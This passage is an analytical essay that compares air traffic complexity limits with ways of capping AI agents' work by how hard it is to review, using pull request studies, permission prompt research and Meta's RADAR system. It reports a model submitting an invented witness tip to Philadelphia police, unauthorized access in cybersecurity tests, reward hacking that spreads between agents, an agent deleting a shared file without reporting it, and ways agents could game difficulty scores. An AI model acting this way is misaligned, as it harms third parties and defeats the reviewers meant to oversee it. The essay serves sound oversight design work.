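European centers also set limits by counting aircraft. Majumdar (2018) describes the practice at the Maastricht center, which controls upper airspace over several countries. Each sector has two limits on the number of flights in a one-minute interval. The "sustained" limit applies to a steady flow over a long time, and the "peak" limit to a spike that should last no more than three minutes. Like the Volpe rule, these limits account for how long an overload lasts but not how complex the traffic is.

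In France, traffic managers set the peak limits themselves. *Occupancy Peak Estimation from Sector Geometry* (2018) describes an attempt to estimate these limits from each sector's shape and the complexity of its traffic. Complexity would help set the limit, as in the FAA's 2018 change, but the limit would still be a number of aircraft. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Human machine collaboration in en route operations* (2025) reports that centers often manage workload by limiting the amount of traffic in each sector.

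The ATM Master Plan, Europe's shared plan for modernizing air traffic management, goes further by calling for the rigid use of standard traffic limits to be replaced with monitoring of controllers' actual workload. Its target date for automated complexity tools was the end of 2022, but the plan's implementation report (2022) put progress at 21% and gave July 2024 as the expected completion date.

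The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, reports in *Better tools for complexity detection* that its complexity tool is in place at Maastricht and in Switzerland, Poland, Bulgaria, Latvia, Malta, Turkey, Georgia and Azerbaijan. The tool helps traffic managers balance workload across sectors. Simion, in *Implementation of TCAST*, describes a Belgian tool that predicts controllers' workload and lets staff try out different arrangements of sectors. The SESAR Deployment Manager lists a completed project that offers complexity tools to traffic managers whose centers have none of their own.

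Staff may have a tool without basing decisions on it. *LSSIP Year 2025 for Austria* (2026), a progress report from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, lists the complexity objective as complete. Yet Austria's own advanced complexity tool was still a prototype, with full use planned for summer 2026. In the meantime, Austrian traffic managers had training on the European network's system and planned to use its complexity functions.

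The clearest example of daily use is the UK tool that displays a complexity model beside its aircraft counts. Its use shows that complexity scores can work in an operational system, but not that anyone restricts traffic because of a high score alone.

Many of the European tools seem intended for decisions about sectors and staff as well as traffic limits. HindSight (2015), an air traffic safety magazine, reports that in 2012 trials outside live operations, a workload model looked useful to supervisors deciding whether to open another sector or change a sector's staffing. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* suggests that its forecasts for a London sector where most aircraft are climbing or descending could be similarly useful.

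A complexity score suits these decisions better than the US alert, because a supervisor who opens another sector doesn't need to identify which flights cause the difficulty and can often wait for a shorter-range, more accurate forecast. The European experience therefore suggests that the obstacles in the United States come from the alert's purpose as well as from the indices.

### Where dynamic density is still in use

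Researchers still use complexity indices in simulations, sector design and performance comparisons between centers. For these uses, they can calculate the index from recorded or simulated traffic and do not need a forecast two hours ahead.

In *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation*, Im, Delahaye and colleagues (2025) used dynamic density only as a check. They simulated a month of traffic in 28 sectors around Brest, France, with a limit of 10 aircraft per sector. A program for each sector could delay departures by up to 30 minutes to reduce overloads. The researchers measured overloads in aircraft-minutes, multiplying the number of excess aircraft by the duration of the overload.

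When the programs gave at least a little weight to overloads in other sectors, they removed about 99% of the total. The researchers then calculated simplified dynamic density, using weights from US airspace, and found that it changed by less than 1%. This may be because short delays move traffic to another time without removing it. Even so, eliminating overloads by count need not make the traffic much less complex.

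NASA researchers have also adapted dynamic density to urban air mobility, a plan for small electric aircraft to carry people and cargo over cities. Spirkovska, Kulkarni and colleagues expect automated systems to control most of this traffic, so their index in *Urban Air Mobility Airspace Dynamic Density* predicts conflicts instead of a controller's workload. It is close to the conflict rate in RTCA's original proposal.

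Their index covers aircraft in narrow corridors and combines five terms: the density of aircraft, the density of clusters, the average size of a cluster, the average distance between nearest neighbors, and the distance between the two closest aircraft. An aircraft belongs to a cluster if it is within 3,750 feet of another member. Most of the terms rise steeply as traffic becomes more crowded. For the two closest aircraft, for example, the term before weighting is

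30 × e^(−20 × distance in nautical miles).

It is about 0.2 at a quarter of a mile and 4.1 at a tenth of a mile. Spirkovska and colleagues chose these numbers because they seemed reasonable and left validation to future work. The forecasts look only 15 minutes ahead by default, and each flight must submit its planned time, speed and altitude at every point on its route. This should make the index easier to forecast than one for ordinary traffic, where controllers often change an aircraft's path on the spot.

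The FAA's newest forecasting system, SMART, could also make complexity easier to estimate in ordinary traffic, because many of its inputs affect workload. Those inputs alone do not show whether SMART calculates a complexity score or only forecasts congestion from the number of flights.

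## What makes an AI agent's work hard to review

An AI agent works in steps, such as reading a file, running a command, editing code or submitting a form on a website. Software can log every step, so the action count (the number of steps an agent takes or submits in a period) is as easy to obtain as the number of aircraft in a sector. Logs don't record review difficulty, which is the time and attention a person needs to judge correctly whether an agent's action or output is acceptable. Researchers have to infer it from what reviewers do, much as the Denver study inferred workload from controllers' actions.

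A reviewer can leave an agent's work waiting or approve it unread. Controllers lack that option because an aircraft keeps flying whether or not they have time for it. An overloaded reviewer is hard to detect because an unread approval looks the same in the records as a careful one.

### Where people check and what a cap can limit

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can show the user a command and wait for permission to run it. Codex and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot let users grant permission for one action, or for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways to ask less often. Users of Devin, another coding agent, approve a plan instead of each step. Other products run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where its commands can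 do little damage, and approve commands there automatically.

Reviewers of code usually check a change after the agent has finished it but before it becomes part of the project. The agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits with a title and a description. The reviewer can read the edited lines, comment on them and ask for corrections, then either merge the change into the project or close the request. For other tasks, people may look only at the finished result or, if something seems wrong, at the transcript, a record of what the agent did.

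A count can limit the work at each of these points. A cap on tool calls stops an agent after a set number of steps. A cap on open pull requests limits how many changes can await review. A cap on agents running in parallel limits how quickly new changes arrive. Such caps are easy to understand and enforce, and they stop an agent that keeps repeating a failed step.

However, an action has no fixed size. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. It counts as one action even if the script changes a thousand files. Combining changes also lowers the count, a problem that aircraft counts don't have because aircraft can't be combined. If an agent puts ten changes of 100 lines each into one pull request, it can satisfy a cap on pull requests, but the reviewer still has 1,000 lines to read.

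### How carefully people read permission prompts

Of 16 users questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but other evidence supports them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them per session.

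People file such reports when something goes wrong, so the 80 cases do not show how often automatic approval leads to harm. Nor would a high approval rate show that the prompts work. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It also notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the task required. A user can therefore approve each step correctly and still get an unacceptable result.

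Anthropic reports that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The demand on users' attention may fall by much less. Suppose a session produces 100 prompts, of which 84 concern harmless commands and take two seconds each, while the other 16 take 30 seconds each. Removing the 84 easy prompts saves 168 of 648 seconds, or 26%. But someone who sees 16 prompts may read each one more carefully than someone who sees 100, though the 84% figure does not show whether this happens.

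The design of permission prompts matters as well as their number. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a tool that makes it easier to grant permission for a limited purpose. Participants using it granted limited permissions in 46.3% of cases, 3.5 times as often as without it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most products still show the raw command on a single line and leave the user to work out its effects.

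### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Pull requests leave better records than permission prompts. Many studies use AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests from GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the part of it that covers projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both. The percentages here follow from their counts:

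| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By people, projects with both kinds | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

Only about one in six of the agents' pull requests had a recorded human review. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans reviewed almost the same share of each. The low overall figure therefore seems to come more from the kind of project than from reviewers ignoring agents' work.

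The content of the reviews differed more. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Excluding these instructions and messages to other automated systems, reviewers left 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. The remaining comments include short ones such as "thanks," so these counts overstate how much checking took place.

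People can also check code without leaving a comment, as when someone who asks an agent for a change reads it before submitting the pull request. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person in the discussion was the pull request's author, compared with 21.5% of human ones. Many of the agents' changes had no independent review if the person who started the agent counts as the author, but that person is an independent reviewer if the agent does.

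Many agent changes may pass without discussion, while the rest take longer to discuss than human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that half of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of human ones. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more comments when reviewing AI-generated code. The samples differ, but the results can both be true because an average over conversations excludes pull requests that nobody discussed.

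Some of that extra discussion has little to do with the code. In one conversation, the agent offered to create a pull request, and the reviewer had to find out that it couldn't. Reviewers also have to judge more than whether the code works. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests, in which reviewers often raised documentation, code style, testing and security.

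### How well size predicts review effort

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to identify high-effort pull requests before anyone reviewed them. They used 33,707 agent pull requests from 2,807 projects in AIDev. They counted the reviews and comments on each pull request and defined the top 20% as high-effort. Their model, a set of decision trees, used information available at submission, such as the number of lines and files changed, the types of file, the length of the description and whether it contained a plan.

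They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen costly pull request above a randomly chosen cheaper one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They compared the model with one that used only the total number of changed lines:

| Test data | Size alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Later pull requests than those used for training | 0.93 | 0.96 |
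| Projects absent from the training data | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Size alone was almost enough in the first test, but it worked poorly in unfamiliar projects, where the other information helped much more. Both models used more information than a plain count. A cap on the number of pull requests treats them all alike, so it distinguishes between them no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5).

If reviewers checked the 20% of pull requests that Dao and colleagues' full model ranked highest, they would find 69% of those that take a lot of effort to review. The researchers looked at some of the cases the model missed and found small, safe-looking changes that stalled because the agent could not deal with subjective feedback.

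Costly cases are also hard to pick out among small changes because they are rare. For pull requests of up to 50 changed lines, the model's AUC was high, at 0.96, but only 3.5% of the fifth it ranked highest were costly. The test included about 1,700 pull requests of this size, so a reviewer would have had to check about 340 to find 12 costly ones. Ranking by size alone did worse, with only 0.9% of the top fifth being costly.

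In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how many comments a pull request would receive and how long it would take to be merged, again from information available at submission. Their models explained 20% of the variance in the number of comments and 12% of the variance in time, with average errors of one comment and 24 hours. Identifying the fifth of pull requests that need the most review effort is easier than predicting a number for every pull request, which may explain much of the difference from Dao's results.

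Pansuriya and colleagues note that a small change can need more discussion than a large, routine one if it raises questions about design or correctness. Air traffic controllers similarly find aircraft on standard routes easier to handle than the same number on unusual ones. Time to merge also depends on when a reviewer is free, which no property of the change can predict.

The quality of the existing code may matter too. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a preregistered study of 465 agent pull requests, relates a measure of code quality to how much text AI reviewers process. This is not a measure of human effort, but a person would probably also find a change harder to check if the surrounding code is confusing.

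### What comments do not measure

Dao's effort score has the same weakness as the count of controllers' actions at Denver. A reviewer who studies a change for an hour and approves it without comment adds at most one review to the score. A change that nobody reads adds nothing, so it looks like the easiest kind of work.

This could affect many of the pull requests in the study. Agents' changes were merged within a minute of submission in 28.3% of cases. Nearly all of these came from Codex, for which the rate was 42.9%, compared with 2.9% or less for the three other agents listed. Some users may have read the code in Codex before submitting it, but a minute is too short for a careful review on GitHub.

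The model therefore predicts how much recorded discussion a change will attract, which depends only partly on how hard the change is to judge. If reviewers routinely approve a certain kind of change with little scrutiny, the model will rate such changes as easy to review, even if they contain errors that a careful reader would need an hour to find.

### A single false police tip

On July 18, 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account through a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything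 destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. The police had not noticed the tip because the notification email went to spam. They did not investigate it, but called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact.

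An action count records the tip as one form submission, so any cap that let the agent submit even one form would have allowed it. The text was only a few sentences long, so its length would not have stood out either.

A reviewer can read the tip in seconds but needs some context to judge it. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description," although the web page didn't describe a suspect. A reviewer who saw only the text might have taken it for a harmless test entry. To recognize the problem, the reviewer had to know that the form belonged to a real police department and that no witness existed.

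### Searching millions of transcripts

Checking an agent's work afterwards can mean searching through far more material than people could read. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents but missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth.

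The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review all 9.2 million. The number of transcripts determined how much work the search took, but it was almost no help in predicting how many incidents the search would find. The search also relied on AI reviewers, which can make mistakes.

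### Equal counts, different rates of cheating

Two agents can take the same number of steps and differ greatly in how often their work is acceptable. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists how often 20 models cheated on tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

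Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A reviewer who checked only whether free space had increased would have concluded that the agent succeeded. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have had to ask who was using the file.

When an agent cheats less often, there are fewer cases to correct, but each one is harder to find. Suppose a reviewer reads randomly chosen runs and recognizes every case of cheating. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the reviewer must read 4 runs if the agent cheats in 62.8% of runs, and 373 if it cheats in 0.8%. People reading hundreds of acceptable runs may also stop paying close attention, as users do with permission prompts.

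Gray Swan designed its scenarios to test for cheating, so the rates may differ in everyday work. But they vary so much between models that the same cap on actions could leave reviewers with very different amounts of bad work.

### When one agent's cheating affects others

The rate can also change when agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, which counted as cheating.

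This setup makes review harder because submissions that cheat pass the tests while honest ones fail, so a reviewer who relies on the results accepts the wrong submissions.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record.

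Suppose 20 agents each submit one pull request. At these rates, a reviewer could expect about one cheat if the agents had seen only honest work, and about 19 if they had all seen an accepted cheat. The number of pull requests is the same in both cases, and their size may be too, so the reviewer also needs to know what the agents read beforehand. Similarly, the difficulty of an aircraft's climb depends on the other aircraft around it.

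Catching cheats did not always prevent more cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, cheating reached 30% after three rounds without warnings and 12% with them. The cheating rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbor and 2% among those without any.

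The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The results do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

The effect sometimes carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, although that problem's record was empty. Of the agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated on the second problem. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, as the rate was then 39%. In the large networks, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

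## Limiting AI agents by review difficulty instead of action counts

None of the aviation studies involved AI agents, so applying their lessons to agents is an inference. The problems are similar because both involve a person with a fixed amount of time and a limit that counts items that take very different amounts of it. But most of an agent's work can wait in a queue, while an aircraft in flight cannot, and an agent can influence the score its work receives.

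### An invented example

Suppose a reviewer can spend all of each hour reviewing agents' changes, and a cap allows 30 changes an hour. The cap implies two minutes per change, much as the FAA's old rule assumed 36 seconds per aircraft. The reviewing figures are invented.

In one hour, the agents have 40 trivial edits to make, which take 30 seconds each to check, or 20 minutes in all. The cap stops them after 30 edits, so the reviewer has nothing to do for 45 minutes. In another hour, they submit 12 changes, and the cap lets all of them through even though they take 90 minutes to review. Ten of the changes need two minutes each, and the other two need 35 minutes each.

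With TBX, their modified aircraft count, Prevot and Lee kept the existing limit and adjusted the count. An organization could do the same here by scoring each change in routine-action equivalents, with one equivalent standing for two minutes of review:

| Work submitted | Action count | Review time | Routine-action equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 trivial edits | 40 | 20 minutes | 40 × 0.25 = 10 |
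| 12 changes | 12 | 90 minutes | 10 × 1 + 2 × 17.5 = 45 |

The limit stays at 30. The edits now pass easily, and the 12 changes are 15 over.

Scoring the trivial edits as zero would be a mistake, because 400 of them at 30 seconds each would take the reviewer more than three hours. NASA's corridor simulation effectively scored some aircraft as zero, and TBX then came out far too low.

The example assumes that everyone knows the review times in advance. In practice, a computer would have to estimate them.

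### Systems that already weigh agents' actions

Most products that ask for approval while an agent is running do so for each command or call, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead advises organizations to match human intervention to each action's risk, reversibility and complexity.

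*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system of this kind at the company that owns Facebook. Over a year, code changes per developer rose by 51% and significant lines per change rose by 106%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer's output in lines roughly tripled, but a count of changes would show an increase of only 51%. The share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell.

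Meta's system, RADAR, decides which changes can skip human review. For most AI-generated changes, it works as follows:

1. Fixed rules exclude some changes, such as those to open-source code.
2. A machine-learning model ranks changes by how likely they are to cause a failure in live services. Only the safest 50% qualify if they come from a trusted type of task, and the safest 20% otherwise.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a person. One such sign is "high calculated review effort."
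4. An approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused serious failures a fiftieth as often. But RADAR's rules already select safer changes, so both rates would probably be lower even if its review added nothing.

The software company Vercel uses a simpler division into low and high risk. *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how Vercel's AI agent approves low-risk pull requests and leaves high-risk ones to people. Both companies mainly score the risk of a change, which can differ from the time needed to review it. For example, a one-line change to a payment system may be dangerous but quick to check.

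### What could go into a difficulty score

The evidence on agents' work suggests five candidate terms:

| Term | What it would measure | When a computer can calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | How costly a wrong approval would be | Often before the action, from the tool and its inputs |
| Size | How much there is to read | Once the agent has drafted the change |
| Dependence on other agents' changes | How much other work the reviewer has to check | Partly before the action, from a log of what the agent has read |
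| Novelty | Whether the reviewer can treat the change as routine | Before the action for a known type of task, otherwise after drafting |
| Test coverage | How far automatic checks can replace reading | Once the agent has drafted the change |

Several terms can only be measured from a draft, but this is less of an obstacle than it was for air traffic. A traffic manager needs to know about conflicts an hour or more ahead, and so has to rely on a forecast. An agent can often draft a change in a separate copy of the project, without affecting the original, and a computer can then measure the change itself. GitHub's *The cost of saying yes has changed* recommends using drafts in this way. A request that seems small may produce four changed lines and a passing test, or it may turn out to affect the code that checks users' identities. In the second case, the team learns within half an hour that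 the request is larger than it seemed.

Drafting doesn't help with a command that acts immediately, such as one that runs an unfamiliar script. The system would have to run the script in a sandbox first or treat its effects as unknown.

The files a change affects may predict how hard it is to review better than its description does. When Dao and colleagues tried to identify pull requests in unfamiliar projects that would take a lot of effort to review, a model using only file names and locations had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for size alone. A language model that used the description scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

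Novelty can correct a misleading impression from size. Pansuriya and colleagues found that some changes to several files looked risky but passed quickly because they were routine in that project. Test coverage is less dependable. If passing the faulty test in Vaid's experiments had lowered the difficulty score, the cheating submissions would have scored as easier to review.

### A separate rule for irreversible actions

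Reversibility should be kept out of the sum of review minutes, because the time an action takes to review doesn't show how easily it can be undone. The false police tip took seconds to read, but once the police had it, nobody could be sure of undoing its effects. A large change to a program may take an hour to review, yet be reversible in a moment.

Irreversible actions may also be rare in an agent's records. Their fitted weight could then be far too low without much effect on the score's average accuracy, as may have happened with near conflicts in the Denver study. Adding up the weights could also let an irreversible action through even if its own weight is sensible. If the agents in the example also send one message to all customers and it counts as five equivalents, the hour with 40 edits scores 15, which is half the limit, and the message goes out because the rest of the work was easy.

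In several designs, irreversibility alone is therefore enough to require human review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent ask a person when its chance of success is too low, when the action is irreversible, or when the action costs more than the agent may spend. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that requires approval for any irreversible or potentially harmful action. The agent has to ask before it acts, because asking after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control," as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out.

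Someone still has to decide which actions are irreversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes, from R0, which includes simple reading, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. Deleting a public message, for example, doesn't make its readers forget it. Software assigns the class before the agent acts, based on the tool and its inputs, and puts any tool it doesn't recognize in R4.

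Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools. One of the two then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of the 148 ratings from this review, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Some disagreements were about who could undo an action and whether outsiders might have seen its result.

An agent's action can also become harder to undo over time. In one of their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased later work by someone else. An organization that relies on undoing agents' changes would have to check those changes before other people or agents build on them.

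Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded agent runs to see when their rules would have asked for approval. One rule puts an action in the strictest class if it could send data out after the agent has read some. They compared this with a simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing:

| Rule | Attack-related actions stopped for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
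| Reading or writing | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Five classes, with the agent's earlier steps | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The two rules produced almost the same number of approval requests, so a cap on that number would not have distinguished them. All 11 additional cases depended on treating a web page visit as a possible way to leak data, and the runs came from a single older model. The replay doesn't show whether a person would have made the right decision when asked.

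### Choosing what to hold back

A limit based on review times largely avoids MITRE's objection that a high score doesn't show what to remove, because each change has its own score. In the example, the 12 changes total 45 equivalents, 15 over the limit. Holding back one of the 35-minute changes lowers the total to 27.5, while holding back all ten routine changes lowers it only to 35.

Adding up the scores is less accurate when changes depend on one another. If both large changes modify the same part of a program, a reviewer who has understood one may need only 15 minutes for the other. The computer would then have to recalculate the total leaving out one change at a time, as Lai and Zelinski did for flights.

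Because the work can wait, the system can delay a change instead of rejecting it. The reviewer can spend 55 minutes of the first hour checking one large change and the ten routine ones, then check the other large change in the next hour. But if new routine changes keep arriving and the system always holds back the change with the highest score, nobody will ever review the large change. The system should raise a change's priority as it waits.

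Dao and colleagues raise a similar concern about size limits, which can penalize large changes that a project needs. They suggest exempting changes linked to a known issue.

Some work, such as a repair during a service failure, can't wait in a queue, which puts the reviewer in much the same position as an air traffic controller. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review takes longer than the time available, individual approval is impossible, and the organization has to choose between letting the agent act and not automating the task.

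### Errors on the hardest work

Like the Cleveland equation, a score for agents' work would probably be least accurate for the hardest items, because regression pulls its estimates toward the average. The 12 changes in the example take an average of 7.5 minutes. Suppose a model explains 20% of the variance in review time, the share that Pansuriya and colleagues achieved for the number of comments. If the relation is a straight line, its average estimate for a 35-minute change is

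7.5 + 0.20 × (35 − 7.5) = 13 minutes.

The model's estimate for a two-minute change is 6.4 minutes. The estimates for all 12 changes still add up to the correct total of 90 minutes. But in an hour with only the two large changes, the model would predict 26 minutes of work instead of 70, and both changes would pass.

A reviewer can correct a wrong estimate more easily than a controller can. After five minutes with a change, the reviewer may see that it will take much longer than predicted, and the system can then raise the change's score and hold back other work. Sending changes with very uncertain estimates to the reviewer early in the hour would leave more time for such corrections.

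Reviewers may also make more mistakes as the load rises. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for a set number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to check everything. The best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of dangerous ones through. A large volume of routine requests also made the reviewer more likely to approve a harmful action.

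These results follow from the assumed decline in reliability, which Turan did not measure in people. They are consistent with the evidence that users approve prompts without reading them, a habit that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue." If the decline is real, a limit should leave some of the reviewer's time free. In the example, a limit of 25 equivalents would leave ten minutes.

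### How an agent could lower its score

A difficulty score can reward an agent for splitting up its changes, just as an action cap rewards it for combining them. Suppose the score is the square of the number of files changed, because any two files may affect each other. One change to ten files scores 100, but splitting it into two changes of five files each lowers the total to 50, even though the reviewer still has to check whether the two halves work together.

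Descriptions are even easier to alter. Dao and colleagues found that agents were less likely to abandon pull requests that included a plan, and they recommend quickly rejecting complex ones without a plan. Their software recognized a plan by words such as "plan:" or "steps:". If a project used the same test to screen pull requests, an agent could pass by adding one of those words. Training or instructions that reward accepted changes could be enough to produce this habit, even if the agent had no intention to deceive.

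The common-sense conditions that Masalonis and colleagues list for complexity measures suggest some safeguards for scoring agents' actions by review difficulty. Adding an action should never lower the total score. Splitting a task should not lower it either, which a system could ensure by scoring all changes for the same task together. Rewording the description of a change should not affect the score unless the change itself is different. The drawback of this last condition is that the score would not reflect the reviewer time a clear description can save.

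Waghmare and Sufi take similar precautions. Their software relies on a tool's description of itself only if it comes from a trusted source. It also doesn't treat a database command as read-only just because it begins with "SELECT," since such a command can call a function that changes something.

A record of past results is harder to fake. Before RADAR approves changes from a type of task, it checks the past 60 days for failures, reversals and human rejections. According to Adams and colleagues, identical code from two types of task can be treated differently because one type has a history of reversals. An agent could still build a good record with easy work before submitting something harmful, so the record can't replace a check of the change itself.

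### Learning from reviews

Researchers had to recruit controllers and supervisors to rate air traffic, but a company that reviews agents' work generates data every day. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and checking the quality of a sample of reviews. It also suggests testing whether reviewers notice harmless but incorrect proposals, which software would block from taking effect.

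Planting errors in an agent's work can show whether reviewers who approve it quickly are checking it carefully. If reviewers who approve in ten seconds miss most of the planted errors, their short review times should not count as evidence that the work is easy to review.

The data will still have gaps, because if low-risk changes skip human review, nobody learns how long they would have taken to review or what a reviewer would have found. Forecasters had a similar problem with sector overloads, which traffic managers usually prevented before anyone could record them. Sending a small random share of the low-risk changes to reviewers would help fill these gaps.

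An organization can also test a score before relying on it. Vercel first ran its classifier without acting on the results and spent about three weeks adjusting it. It then showed the labels to engineers, who could mark them as incorrect, before letting the classifier approve changes.

### The case for keeping action counts

Anyone can check a plain action count against a log, it takes almost no effort to calculate, and there is little to argue about once people agree on what an action is. Difficulty and risk are easier to dispute. Turan had an AI model play three kinds of reviewer, who labeled 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. The three agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a team whose work was held back because of a difficulty or risk score would have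 grounds to challenge it.

A score also needs maintenance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classifier hard to maintain. The score's weights may also become outdated when a company switches to a new model.

A cap on the number of changes is useful even alongside a good score, because if the score wrongly rates a harmful kind of change as trivial, the cap limits how many get through before someone notices. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR keeps daily caps of 10 to 2,000 changes for each type of AI task in addition to its risk checks, with higher caps for types that have a good safety record.

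As with the FAA's current MAP, an organization could keep the action count as the trigger and use measured workload to set the threshold. The cap would be the reviewer's available time divided by the average review time for that kind of work. If a reviewer has 60 minutes available each hour and an edit takes 30 seconds to review, the cap would be 120 edits an hour.

The 12 mixed changes take an average of 7.5 minutes each to review, so the cap would be eight an hour. This is better than 30, but if the eight include both large changes, the review takes 82 minutes. Separate caps would work better if the organization can tell large changes from routine ones beforehand. One large change and ten routine ones an hour would take 55 minutes, and the reviewers would not need a combined score.
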